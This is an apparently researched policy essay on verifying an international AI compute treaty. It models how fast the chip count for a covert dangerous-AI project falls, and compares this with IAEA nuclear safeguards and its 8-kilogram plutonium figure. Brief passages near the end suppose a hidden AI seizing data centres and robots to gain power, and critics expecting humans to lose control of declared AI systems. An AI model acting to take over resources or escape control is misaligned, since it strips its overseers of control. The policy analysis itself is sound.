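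A thief can run a stolen model straight away, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen algorithm, so chip accounting still helps after the algorithm leaks. The damage lasts longer, though, because the thief can use the algorithm in every later model. A single leak permanently lowers the significant quantity, and a steady supply of new ideas continues to lower it.

MIRI proposes a ban to stop the supply of new algorithms, but it would not affect the secrets that companies already have when it starts. Scher suggests guarding those secrets too, while admitting that many are small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Guarding them would delay a covert project at the start but give no assurance about its later progress.

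### Small experiments are hard to see

Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, that examined the methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100-equivalents is half the computing capacity that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep undeclared, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the training compute at which a developer would need approval. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

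The reply is that small results often fail to scale, so researchers eventually need a bigger and more visible test. This is a good answer for academics or hobbyists, but a weaker one for a government with enough hidden chips to train a dangerous model, because the government could run the larger tests on those chips. Scher also considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban.

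Better training data would be even harder to police. Small projects gain a lot from it, and Scher expects improvements in data to be difficult to detect. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a model was trained on, but these are not ready to use. Even if they were, inspectors would need a rule for deciding which data was too good to allow.

Whistleblowers and interviews would also be less useful against a covert project that used AI systems for most of its research. Scher suggests keeping AI systems from becoming good at AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data. This would not affect existing models that already have some of that skill. Governments could restrict declared chips to running approved models, but hidden chips could still run others.

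### Countries outside the treaty

In a reply to critics, the MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that research in countries outside the treaty would reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous AI. In the extreme case, this research could cancel out the members' compute advantage, though the team thinks a country with few chips would need many years to achieve that. Researchers might also move to a country outside the treaty, and a member government could secretly pay for work there.

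The team's main remedy is to deny these countries advanced chips and the machines that make them. Treaty members would also have to forbid their citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue would risk arrest, while those who stayed could get funding for safer work. If that failed, members could then impose sanctions, carry out sabotage, and seize or destroy hardware.

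Denying a country chips would limit its large training runs much more than its small experiments, which are enough to develop many new methods. If researchers outside the treaty published a better algorithm, covert projects everywhere could use it, even inside member states. Suppose non-members kept up a third of the world's former research effort and published everything. By the same arithmetic as before, the compute needed would fall by about 1.1× to 1.3× a year over a decade, even if every member obeyed the ban. Scher and colleagues themselves think that a deal between the United States and China alone, without global enforcement, would probably last just a couple of years before the next country caught up.

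### Speech and public scrutiny

A ban on publishing and teaching research is a ban on speech, and it is unclear whether American courts would allow it. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out independently. Scher and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also used its arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996.

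Nuclear secrecy covered a field that governments had largely created, whereas AI research is spread across private companies and universities that have long published much of their work. Scientists have sometimes agreed to limit their own research, as biologists did for certain genetic experiments at the Asilomar conference in 1975, but those limits did not depend on monitoring or prosecuting researchers.

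Scher warns that governments could misuse the powers needed to enforce a research ban for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They also propose narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but it doesn't help a researcher who thinks officials have banned harmless work and who cannot publish the evidence.

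Plan A avoids most of this problem by requiring publication, but accepts more leaks in return. MIRI can answer that the public has less need to examine new research if nobody is building more powerful models. That argument is persuasive during a complete halt, but less so once governments start approving exceptions or consider lifting the ban, because outsiders would then need to check safety claims about research they had not been allowed to see.

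## How small would the significant quantity become over a treaty's life?

If the significant quantity started at 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would be about 62,000 after five years under an effective ban on algorithmic research. If research continued and the compute needed fell threefold a year, it would be about 410. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would be one H100-equivalent. These figures illustrate how much the result depends on the annual efficiency factor g and are not a forecast.

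The starting value of 100,000 H100s is an arbitrary round number. On MIRI's assumptions about speed and utilisation, that many chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, three times the highest training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. But 100,000 is small compared with the number of chips that may already be missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025.

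The figures in the table come from the earlier formula, N(t) = N₀ / gᵗ, where N₀ is the starting value. They use the working values of g for a ban, a cap on compute and continued research.

| g | Regime | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to fall to 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Effective ban | 62,000 | 39,000 | 48 years |
| 1.6 | Cap on compute | 9,500 | 910 | 9.8 years |
| 3 | Research continues, slow case | 410 | 2 | 4.2 years |
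| 10 | Research continues, middle case | 1 | Less than 1 | 2 years |

The last column comes from solving the formula for time, which gives t = ln(N₀/N) / ln g. When progress is fast, a mistake about the starting value makes little difference. If the right N₀ were a million chips, the fall to 1,000 would take 2.1 years longer at g = 3. At g = 1.1 it would take 24 years longer, so negotiators who expected a ban to work would have much more reason to argue about the starting value.

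However, the ban has to work well to do much better than a compute cap. The plausible range for algorithmic progress under a ban went up to 1.5x per year, and at that rate a significant quantity of 100,000 chips would shrink to about 1,700 after ten years, not far from the result for a cap.

### Hidden chips wear out

The formula gives the number of chips a covert project needs, but the number it has also changes, because chips fail and a project hiding from a treaty can't easily order replacements. In the discussion of Plan A that the AI Futures Project hosted, one commenter put the working life of an AI chip at about five years, which is roughly a loss of 20 percent of the stock each year. Nobody in the discussion offered data for this figure, so it is an assumption here too.

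A project that starts with H₀ chips and loses 20 percent a year has H₀ × 0.8ᵗ left after t years. Better methods make each of those chips gᵗ times as useful. Its effective capacity, measured in chips running the methods of the treaty's first day, is therefore

E(t) = H₀ × (0.8 × g)ᵗ

The project's capacity grows only if g is above 1.25. At g = 1.1, the project loses 12 percent of its capacity each year and has 28 percent left after a decade. At g = 1.6, its capacity grows about 12-fold in a decade, compared with 110-fold if the chips never failed. At g = 3, its capacity still grows 2.4-fold every year.

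Suppose a project hides 10,000 chips when it needs 100,000. At g = 1.6, it would have enough after 4.9 years without wear and 9.3 years with it. At g = 3, wear would delay that point only from 2.1 years to 2.6. At g = 1.1, the project would need 24 years without wear and would never have enough with it.

Under a good ban, then, the inspectors' task could get easier over time, but this depends on how quickly chips fail. If 10 percent failed each year, the break-even value of g would be 1.11, almost exactly the working figure for a ban. A careful project could slow its losses by running its chips gently, keeping some switched off as spares, or smuggling in replacements.

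Another commenter on Plan A expected hidden stocks to shrink for human reasons as well. New leaders or staff might change their minds and talk, intelligence agencies would have longer to search, and owners might be tempted to sell their chips to a government buy-back scheme. These reasons are sensible, but nobody has estimated how much they would shrink the stocks each year.

### A longer run needs fewer chips

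In the example, 100,000 chips finish the job in one year. If the project took two years, it would need half as many. But a project that started later could use better methods, so whoever runs the project has to choose between starting early and waiting.

AI companies face the same choice, and Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise for them in a report for Epoch AI. Their argument carries over to a covert project with a fixed number of chips. Suppose it wants a finished model by time T, and has to settle on its training method when the run starts at time S. By then, methods are g to the power S times as efficient as on the treaty's first day. The useful work from each chip is

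gˢ × (T − S)

Starting a little later raises the first term at a proportional rate of ln g per year, and reduces the second at a rate of 1/(T − S). The best starting time is where the two rates are equal, so the best run length is

L = 1 / ln g

This is about 11 months for g = 3 and 5 months for g = 10. For slower progress it is much longer, at 2.1 years for g = 1.6 and 10.5 years for g = 1.1. (Sevilla and colleagues write the result as 1/g because they use g for the continuous growth rate, which is ln g here.)

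Companies also have reason to delay a training run because chips improve and budgets grow. Sevilla and colleagues found that a run should last at most 3.6 years if only hardware improves, 1.2 years if algorithms improve too, and 6.5 months if budgets also keep growing. A covert project can't count on getting newer chips or more of them, so its main reason to delay is better algorithms. If a ban stops algorithms from improving, the project does best to start early and train for years.

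The next table gives the smallest number of chips a project would have to hide on the first day to finish by the end of year ten. The last column assumes that chips wear out at 20 percent a year whether or not anyone uses them.

| g | One-year run, no wear | Best run length, no wear | Best run length, with wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 42,000 chips | 10,000 chips for 10 years | 25,000 chips for 10 years |
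| 1.6 | 1,500 chips | 1,200 chips for 2.1 years | 8,100 chips for 2.9 years |
| 3 | 5 chips | 5 chips for 11 months | 42 chips for a year |

At g = 3, training for longer barely helps the project. Under a ban, it cuts the number of chips needed from 42,000 to 10,000, which offsets part of the ban's benefit. If every project trained for one year, a ban would force projects to hide 29 times as many chips as a compute cap would. If projects chose their best run length, that ratio would fall to about 9, or about 3 with wear. A ban would still be much better than letting research continue at g = 3, with a difference of nearly 600 times in the last column.

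Once chip wear is taken into account, a project under a ban would start on the first day, because its chips fail faster than its methods improve. Each chip would contribute an average of about four years of work over the decade.

A ten-year run would be very hard to carry out. Sevilla and colleagues point to Meta's training log for its OPT model, which shows that failures on a cluster of 128 machines interrupted training at least every day or two. They also note that uncertainty favours short projects, since nobody wants to be locked into an old method when a better one turns up. With every extra year, a spy or a disaffected employee also has another chance to expose the project. However, the project might switch to better data partway through, which would make an early start more attractive than the formula implies.

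How long companies train their models is not much of a guide to how long a covert project would train. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compares the theory with real training runs. A reply defends the theory as setting an upper limit of about a year on training runs while progress stays fast, but accepts that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A covert project has no customers to lose, so its main risk from delay is that somebody finds the chips.

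### Diminishing returns and a possible floor

At g = 10, the formula gives a significant quantity of one hundred-thousandth of a chip after ten years. That would mean one H100 could do in about five minutes what had taken 100,000 of them a year ten years earlier. No one should expect this, which is a good reason not to extend any constant rate very far.

More realistically, the decline slows as ideas get harder to find. Suppose, as in the earlier check on the compute cap, that research effort triples each year before the treaty and then stays level. If the returns to research effort, r, are 1, the significant quantity falls from 100,000 chips to about 23,000 after five years and 13,000 after ten. If r is 2, it falls to 5,300 and then 1,700. With a constant g of 1.6, it fell to 9,500 and then 910.

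The curves differ even more later on. The significant quantity falls to 1,000 chips in 9.8 years at a constant rate of 1.6, in 13.5 years if r is 2, and in almost 150 years if r is 1. Diminishing returns could therefore add decades to a treaty's useful life, but they give little protection at the start. If r is 2, the quantity falls further in the first five years than it would at the constant rate.

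There may also be a floor below which the compute needed can't fall. Byrnes describes two schools of thought in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One holds that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other holds that there are always many more improvements to find, which take thousands of person-years and together save orders of magnitude of compute. Byrnes leans towards the first because, by his estimate, better core learning algorithms have raised efficiency by only about 30 percent a year since the Transformer. Some other gains have hard limits. For example, a number in a model can't take up less than one bit.

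If the first school is right, the significant quantity might level off while developers keep using today's general approach. But Byrnes's 30 percent figure leaves out better data and distillation, which are among the most useful gains for a small project. Measured catch-up progress, which includes them, has been much faster and shows no clear sign yet of reaching a floor.

The human brain gives a very rough idea of how much computation learning can take. A common estimate puts its processing at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years at that speed come to about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 32 H100s for a year on MIRI's assumptions. The estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction, and it leaves out evolution's large contribution before birth. There is also no reason to think that the brain is the most efficient learner possible. But the estimate suggests that the minimum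 hardware needed for general human ability could be far below 100,000 chips.

A floor at 32 chips would not help inspectors much. At g = 3, the significant quantity would fall to that level in a little over seven years. It would pass 100 chips about a year earlier, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters smaller than that to be quite difficult to find. A floor would keep chip accounting workable only if it were at thousands of chips or more, and there is no good evidence that it is that high.

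### Could a new method need only one gaming chip?

The significant quantity has fallen gradually so far, but Byrnes thinks it could collapse. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually find a different way of learning that needs very little hardware. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a system from scratch to human level and then run it at human speed. That would be about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022.

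His main evidence is again the brain. He regards the cortex, its folded outer layer, as a single learning algorithm repeated with small variations about 100 million times. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that researchers have not found yet.

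If he is right, most of a compute treaty's mechanisms would become irrelevant. He expects that tens of thousands of people or groups worldwide could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He also thinks it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from an unimpressive-looking system to superintelligence, whereas the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, AI 2027, put the figure in the millions. Inspectors would have little time to notice. He thinks knowing where all the large data centres are and what they run would help only marginally.

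Contributors to Plan A replied to this argument in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. They said there have been few sudden design improvements that work with far less compute than the largest laboratories use. They added that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. They would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into the search, and they acknowledged that advances in neuroscience might make the search easier.

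The history of the Transformer supports this reply, since most of the measured gain up to 2023 came from changes whose benefit grew with scale. A supporter of Plan A cites this as a reason to doubt that a small laboratory will make the decisive discovery. Byrnes draws the opposite lesson because the Transformer and the LSTM improve along different curves as compute grows. He thinks we can't use the curves for today's models to draw conclusions about a method that works differently. Both readings are possible because only one change of this kind has been measured well.

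Byrnes argues that the long lack of success is explained by how long simple ideas can take to find. Wheels on suitcases, for example, could have appeared many years before they did. Researchers were confused for decades about causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, until Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework. AI might shorten the search, in which case past failure would be weaker evidence about the next ten years. Byrnes expected language models to be a helpful tool, like a search engine, but not to make the discovery themselves. That expectation looks less secure now that AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading companies.

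He estimated that this kind of AI would arrive in "probably 5–25 years". Spreading the probability evenly over that range gives about a one-in-four chance of the discovery within ten years. Few researchers put the chance that high, but even a 1 percent chance each year would add up to almost 10 percent over a decade. No choice of starting value would protect a treaty against the discovery, because the significant quantity would fall to one chip whether it started at 100,000 or a million.

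Keeping the algorithm secret would not solve the problem either. One participant in the Plan A discussion asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments had an extremely efficient algorithm. Each could run many superintelligences without the other knowing. The deal would then last only if both governments feared their own AI too much to run it, even while suspecting that the other side might.

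### Plan A's covert project

Plan A includes a branch in which China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In that scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research and development. A reader who worked through the branch took it to mean that the project would reach "TED-AI" in about 2043 and superintelligence about a year later. TED-AI is AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

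The reader found this far too slow. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and the companies reach superintelligence in 2031 in the branch where they keep racing. The covert project would therefore need more than ten years to do about one year of work, even though nearly all legal research in Plan A is public.

One of the plan's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert project has very little of it. The plan's defenders put a covert project's compute at about a thirtieth of what a leading laboratory had before the deal. They added that the project could not secretly use the expert-level AI available to everyone else to do its AI research, because monitors would notice. In their model, a covert project has about a 10 percent chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040. They put the chance that the deal itself will have broken down or badly decayed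 by then at about 50 percent.

A simple calculation helps to judge who is right. Suppose the racing companies needed one more year of work on 100 million H100-equivalents. With the same methods throughout, 500,000 chips would need 200 years. If the project's methods improve by a factor of g each year, it finishes after T years, where

(gᵀ − 1) / ln g = 200

| g | Time needed, no wear | Time needed, 20 percent wear |
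|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 31 years | Never |
| 1.6 | 9.7 years | 16 years |
| 3 | 4.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 2.9 years |

The reader's dates imply about 14 years from the pause to superintelligence, within the range for g = 1.6. So the timeline is reasonable if regulators hold back the progress that reaches the covert project. If the project's methods improved threefold a year, the timeline would be two or three times too long.

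This calculation assumes that research speed is proportional to compute. A small project would do better than the table suggests if adding researchers and experiments brings diminishing benefits, as Trammell argues, and worse if important ideas can be tested only in very large experiments. The table also leaves out theft. A commenter pointed out that in AI 2027, the leading company used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to create Agent-5, its most advanced system. On MIRI's assumptions, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform that many operations in about two and a half years. In a world like that one, the covert project would spend most of its 14 years working out what to do, and a stolen recipe could save much of that time.

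Another critic thinks the whole schedule is too slow for a different reason. He expects that with millions of expert-level AI systems working legally, someone will lose control and superintelligence will follow within a few years, regardless of regulation. The plan's defenders answered that legal research would be tightly regulated and fully public. This dispute is about whether people can control declared AI systems, so finding every hidden chip would not settle it.

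The same hidden stock could also be more dangerous under a shutdown than under Plan A. One of the plan's authors imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips, the starting value used here. Under Plan A, the project would gain little advantage because everyone else would have advanced AI too. In a shutdown that began in 2030, it might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2040 and be a few years from automating AI research. That implies a g of about 1.26 to 1.58, well above the working figure for a ban. With 20 percent wear a year, the project's effective capacity in 2040 would equal that of 107,000 to 1.1 million of the original chips.

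The critic he was answering, who would rather dismantle the chip industry, thought a covert project would be less likely after such a shutdown and put the chance of spies finding one at over 70 percent. He also thought a hidden AI would find it harder to gain power. Under Plan A, it could try to take over enormous legal data centres and an economy full of robots, but after a shutdown it would have to build most of that itself, where satellites could see it.

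## Has the nuclear significant quantity ever been revised?

The International Atomic Energy Agency has never lowered its main significant quantities. It still uses the figures it presented to its governing board as provisional in the 1970s: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. In the 1990s, critics argued that the first two were about eight times too high. The agency kept them, partly because lower values would have cost much more to enforce. Its reasons matter for an AI treaty, which might need a cut of that size every few years.

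### Where the values came from

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. The 1972 model inspection agreement requires the agency to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, but does not specify the quantities. The agency took its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium from a 1967 UN report, which had estimated how much material a state would need for one weapon. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, write that a panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, advised on the values.

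The IAEA explained in the early 1980s that choosing the numbers was a matter of policy as well as physics. Low-enriched uranium got a higher value, 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would have to process it further before using it in a weapon. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about the same amount. The experts' detailed reasoning is harder to trace. Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012), in *Significant Quantities Rant*, say they have seen no discussion of what kind of weapon the panel had in mind when it recommended 25 kilograms.

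Moore says it is wrong to call a significant quantity the minimum needed for a bomb, as people often do. The values apply to a state building its first weapon, and the agency set aside the more sophisticated techniques of the nuclear powers as special cases. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Any such value therefore depends on both the material and an assumed level of skill. The significant quantity of compute likewise depends on which training methods a covert project has.

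### How the values guide inspections

A significant quantity sets how large a loss inspectors look for, but they also need to know how sure they must be of finding it, and how soon. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman report in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) that the advisory group recommended at least a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with a false alarm rate below 5 percent. The deadline for detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The table combines the conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the timeliness goals that Carlson and colleagues list.

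| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Separated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. An equally cautious AI inspector would assume that a covert project had its building, power supply and code ready before it took the chips.

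At each plant, inspectors check that nobody has removed a significant quantity, even a little at a time, over the accounting period, which is usually a year. They also check more often for sudden removals. Heinonen (2017), who used to run the agency's safeguards department, writes that in practice the agency gives more weight to the quantity than to the timing. A lower significant quantity would make both checks harder. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value to 4 kilograms would mean inspecting about twice as often.

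### Cochran and Paine ask for an eightfold cut

In August 1994, two members of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asking the agency to lower its significant quantities to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. German authorities had recently seized smuggled nuclear material that they believed came from Russia, and the amounts looked small compared with the official values.

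Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, argued that American designers had known since the early 1950s how to build weapons with far less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, and that much of that knowledge had since become public. Inspections also covered countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, so the agency had no reason to assume a cheating state would be inexperienced. Because a state could also take material from several plants at once, Cochran and Paine wanted the value set well below what one weapon requires. American domestic rules were already stricter, with the tightest security starting at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235.

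They gave an example of what a lower value would change. Suppose 15 kilograms of plutonium a year get stuck in a fuel plant's equipment, where the operator can measure it only to within 10 percent. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kilograms, close enough to 8 to worry an agency using the 8-kilogram value. If the value were 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out four years earlier.

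Many weapons experts agreed that the plutonium value was too high, though not all of them wanted to lower it to 1 kilogram. In press reports that Cochran and Paine reprinted, the physicist Richard Garwin suggested 4 kilograms or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had run weapon design at Los Alamos, called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". He accepted that skilled designers could use less material but doubted that terrorists could.

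The nuclear industry suspected another motive. An executive at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels said the real aim was to shut down reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The executive also said that refitting plants to measure smaller amounts would be ruinously expensive. Cochran did say the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce, but that view has no bearing on how much plutonium a weapon needs.

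IAEA spokesman David Kyd said the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but that its member states set them. He added that the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections could easily double if it had to account for smaller losses.

The head of the safeguards department replied formally in September 1994. He wrote that repeated reviews over more than 25 years, which covered the spread of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, had not produced enough reason to change the values. He also correctly pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, so protection does not stop at 8 kilograms, although at a large plant that chance can be tiny.

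Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues offer a better defence of the existing figure. They find Cochran and Paine convincing, at least for states with skilled designers, but still value it because governments have agreed on it and it doesn't require anyone to judge a particular state's skill. A published estimate of each country's bomb-making ability would be much harder to negotiate.

The agency did reform its inspections in the 1990s, though for a different reason. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had a secret weapons programme, which routine checks at declared sites had missed. From 1993, the agency developed measures such as environmental sampling and unannounced inspections. The Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, gives inspectors access to places beyond the declared plants in countries that accept it. These changes made a hidden programme easier to find but did not change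 the 8-kilogram value. In 2004, the advisory group judged the agency's inspection criteria "basically sound", according to Kuperman and colleagues.

### Material unaccounted for

To check a plant's plutonium, inspectors take the amount present at the start of the year, add what came in and subtract what went out. The difference between this expected amount and what the operator measures at the end of the year is called material unaccounted for. Plutonium powder sticks to equipment, and the plutonium in scrap and waste is hard to measure, so a plant will usually have some material unaccounted for even when nobody has diverted plutonium.

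Measurement error at a large plant can exceed a significant quantity. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. A 1 percent error in measuring that plutonium is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still, because they also have to avoid false alarms. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. To keep false alarms down to 5 percent, inspectors must set the alarm at 1.645σ. A real loss will set off that alarm 95 percent of the time only if it is another 1.645σ larger, so

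smallest reliably detectable loss = 3.29σ

For a large reprocessing plant, Kuperman and colleagues give this loss as 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. That implies a σ of about 75 kilograms and an alarm threshold of about 123 kilograms. If somebody took 8 kilograms, the alarm would go off about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nobody took anything.

The agency knew it could not detect the loss of a single significant quantity this way, so it adopted a looser goal based on what instruments could achieve. In AI terms, it raised its tolerance to the detection floor, the smallest loss that accounting can reliably distinguish from error, even though this was far above the significant quantity. If an AI treaty did the same, the accounts could pass inspection every year even if enough chips for a dangerous project were missing.

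A smaller Japanese plant had trouble accounting for a much smaller amount of plutonium. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai started up in 1988, and plutonium soon began to collect inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which it was processed. The operator, PNC, worked with Los Alamos on instruments that could measure the stuck material without dismantling anything, but the overall uncertainty was still about 15 percent. By 1994, around 69 kilograms were unaccounted for, which made the uncertainty just over 10 kilograms. Even if all the plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the agency could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that somebody had taken enough for a weapon.

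The agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open. PNC resisted until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public. PNC then shut the plant, recovered the plutonium, and installed new gloveboxes and better instruments, which cost $100 million in all. In November 1996, it announced that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for, which was still at least one significant quantity. Even in a country that generally cooperated with inspectors, the clean-up took more than two years, while the agency's goal was to detect a loss of such material within a month.

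CNIC's *Data*, an inventory of Japan's separated plutonium, also points out that yearly discrepancies below one significant quantity may add up to more than one. At Tokai's older reprocessing plant, the discrepancy accumulated since 1977 was 206 kilograms in January 2003. A few months later, Japan revised it to 59 kilograms, attributing the rest to liquid waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay. Kuperman and colleagues question how anyone could know those amounts so precisely.

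Where measurement falls short, the agency seals tanks, watches storage pools with cameras, and can inspect at short notice. These help, but a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and tanks for cameras and seals to cover everything.

### How far the comparison works for chips

Counting chips is more like counting reactor fuel than measuring plutonium in a tank. At a typical research reactor, the fuel comes in solid assemblies, each containing at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to notice if even one is missing, although it holds far less than a significant quantity. Chips are also separate objects, and each can carry a serial number. A count of numbered objects need not be off by 1 percent, even when there are millions of them, although chip accounts have other sources of error.

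Inspectors would still have to check that the objects were genuine. At reactors they test a sample of fuel assemblies for dummies, and at data centres they would have to check that declared chips were not broken or weaker ones with false labels. They would also need an inventory to check against. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares a confidential report on all the hardware in a data centre with the itemised list of material that a nuclear facility submits, but rates the feasibility of such reports as low for now because no international body has the power to demand them.

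Small diversions from many sites are a bigger worry with chips than with nuclear material. In the early 1980s, the IAEA thought it very unlikely that a state would take less than one significant quantity from each of many plants, because it would need so many people's help. It also thought that inspections strict enough to prevent this would be politically unacceptable. But people already smuggle chips on a large scale, so negotiators of an AI treaty could not dismiss the problem as easily.

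Iraq is a warning for both nuclear and chip inspections, because even perfect accounts of declared sites give inspectors no information about undeclared ones. Chip accounting is meant to avoid this problem by starting from what factories made rather than what governments declared. If the production records are complete, this should work better for chips than for uranium, which a state can mine for itself.

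A significant quantity of plutonium matters most in a country without nuclear weapons. The IAEA noted that it would have hardly any political or military meaning in a nuclear-armed state. The United States and China, the main parties to any likely AI treaty, already have advanced AI, so the significant quantity of compute for them would depend on what a covert project could add to the models its government already had.

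Nuclear material and compute differ most in how fast the required amount can fall. Weapon designers learned to use less material, but the physical properties of plutonium and uranium limit how little they can use. Compute may have a physical minimum too, but nobody knows where it is. After half a century of weapon design, Cochran and Paine's figure differed from the agency's by a factor of eight. The compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by that factor in less than two years at g = 3, and in about four and a half years at g = 1.6. At g = 1.1, the working figure for an effective ban, it would take about 22 years.

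The agency's significant quantity for plutonium has not changed in nearly half a century. If an AI treaty left its significant quantity of compute unchanged for as long, and a ban held algorithmic progress to 1.1× a year, the value would end up about a hundred times too high.

The IAEA could tolerate an outdated figure partly because it was going out of date far more slowly than a figure for AI compute would. The same obstacles to revision would apply to AI, since the governments that would have to approve a lower value would also have to pay for the extra inspections and accept them in their own countries.

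## Should the tolerance tighten on a schedule?

The tolerance should probably tighten on a schedule, unless the United States and China both have good reason to think that a research ban is working. Governments would agree to all the cuts when they sign, before any of them knows which cut will be inconvenient. The nuclear figure stayed at 8 kilograms partly because every reduction needed fresh consent from the governments it would burden, and a schedule avoids that problem. But negotiators would have to guess the right pace in advance, and cuts do little good once the tolerance is smaller than the errors in the accounts.

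Instead of automatic yearly cuts, negotiators could set a low figure at the start and keep it, tie the cuts to measured progress in algorithms, or let a governing body revise the figure when it sees fit.

### Four rules compared

Suppose that inspectors start with a tolerance of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that the significant quantity is 100,000, the starting value used earlier. A covert project could then hide only a tenth of the chips it needs without raising an alarm. If the tolerance falls by a factor of c each year and the compute needed falls by a factor of g, this safety margin after t years is

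margin = 10 × (c / g)ᵗ

The tolerance is too loose once the margin drops below 1. It is needlessly strict when the margin reaches the hundreds, because inspectors are then looking for far fewer chips than a training run would need. The table is based on one-year training runs and leaves out chip wear.

| Rule | Compute needed falls 1.1× a year | Compute needed falls 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10,000 | Too loose after 24 years | Too loose after 2.1 years |
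| Automatic cuts of 1.6× a year | 91 chips after ten years, when a project would need 39,000 | Too loose after 3.7 years |
| Cuts that follow measured progress, one year late | 4,200 chips after ten years, with a margin of 9 | Margin of 3, but too loose after 2.2 years if inspectors measure only 1.1× |
| A review every three years that restores the tenfold margin | Margin stays between 7.5 and 10 | Too loose for the last 11 months before each review |

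A fixed tolerance is simple, and nobody has to renegotiate it. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent arguments about interpretation. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. If a ban held algorithmic progress to 1.1× a year, a tolerance of 10,000 chips would work for a generation. But if progress ran at 1.6× a year, the tolerance would have to be set at about 900 chips to last even ten years, and at 3× it would have to be below two.

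Delay before the treaty takes effect also uses up the margin. MIRI imagined its agreement starting roughly one to two years after it proposed the thresholds. At g = 3, a two-year delay would use up a factor of nine, almost the whole tenfold margin, before the first inspection.

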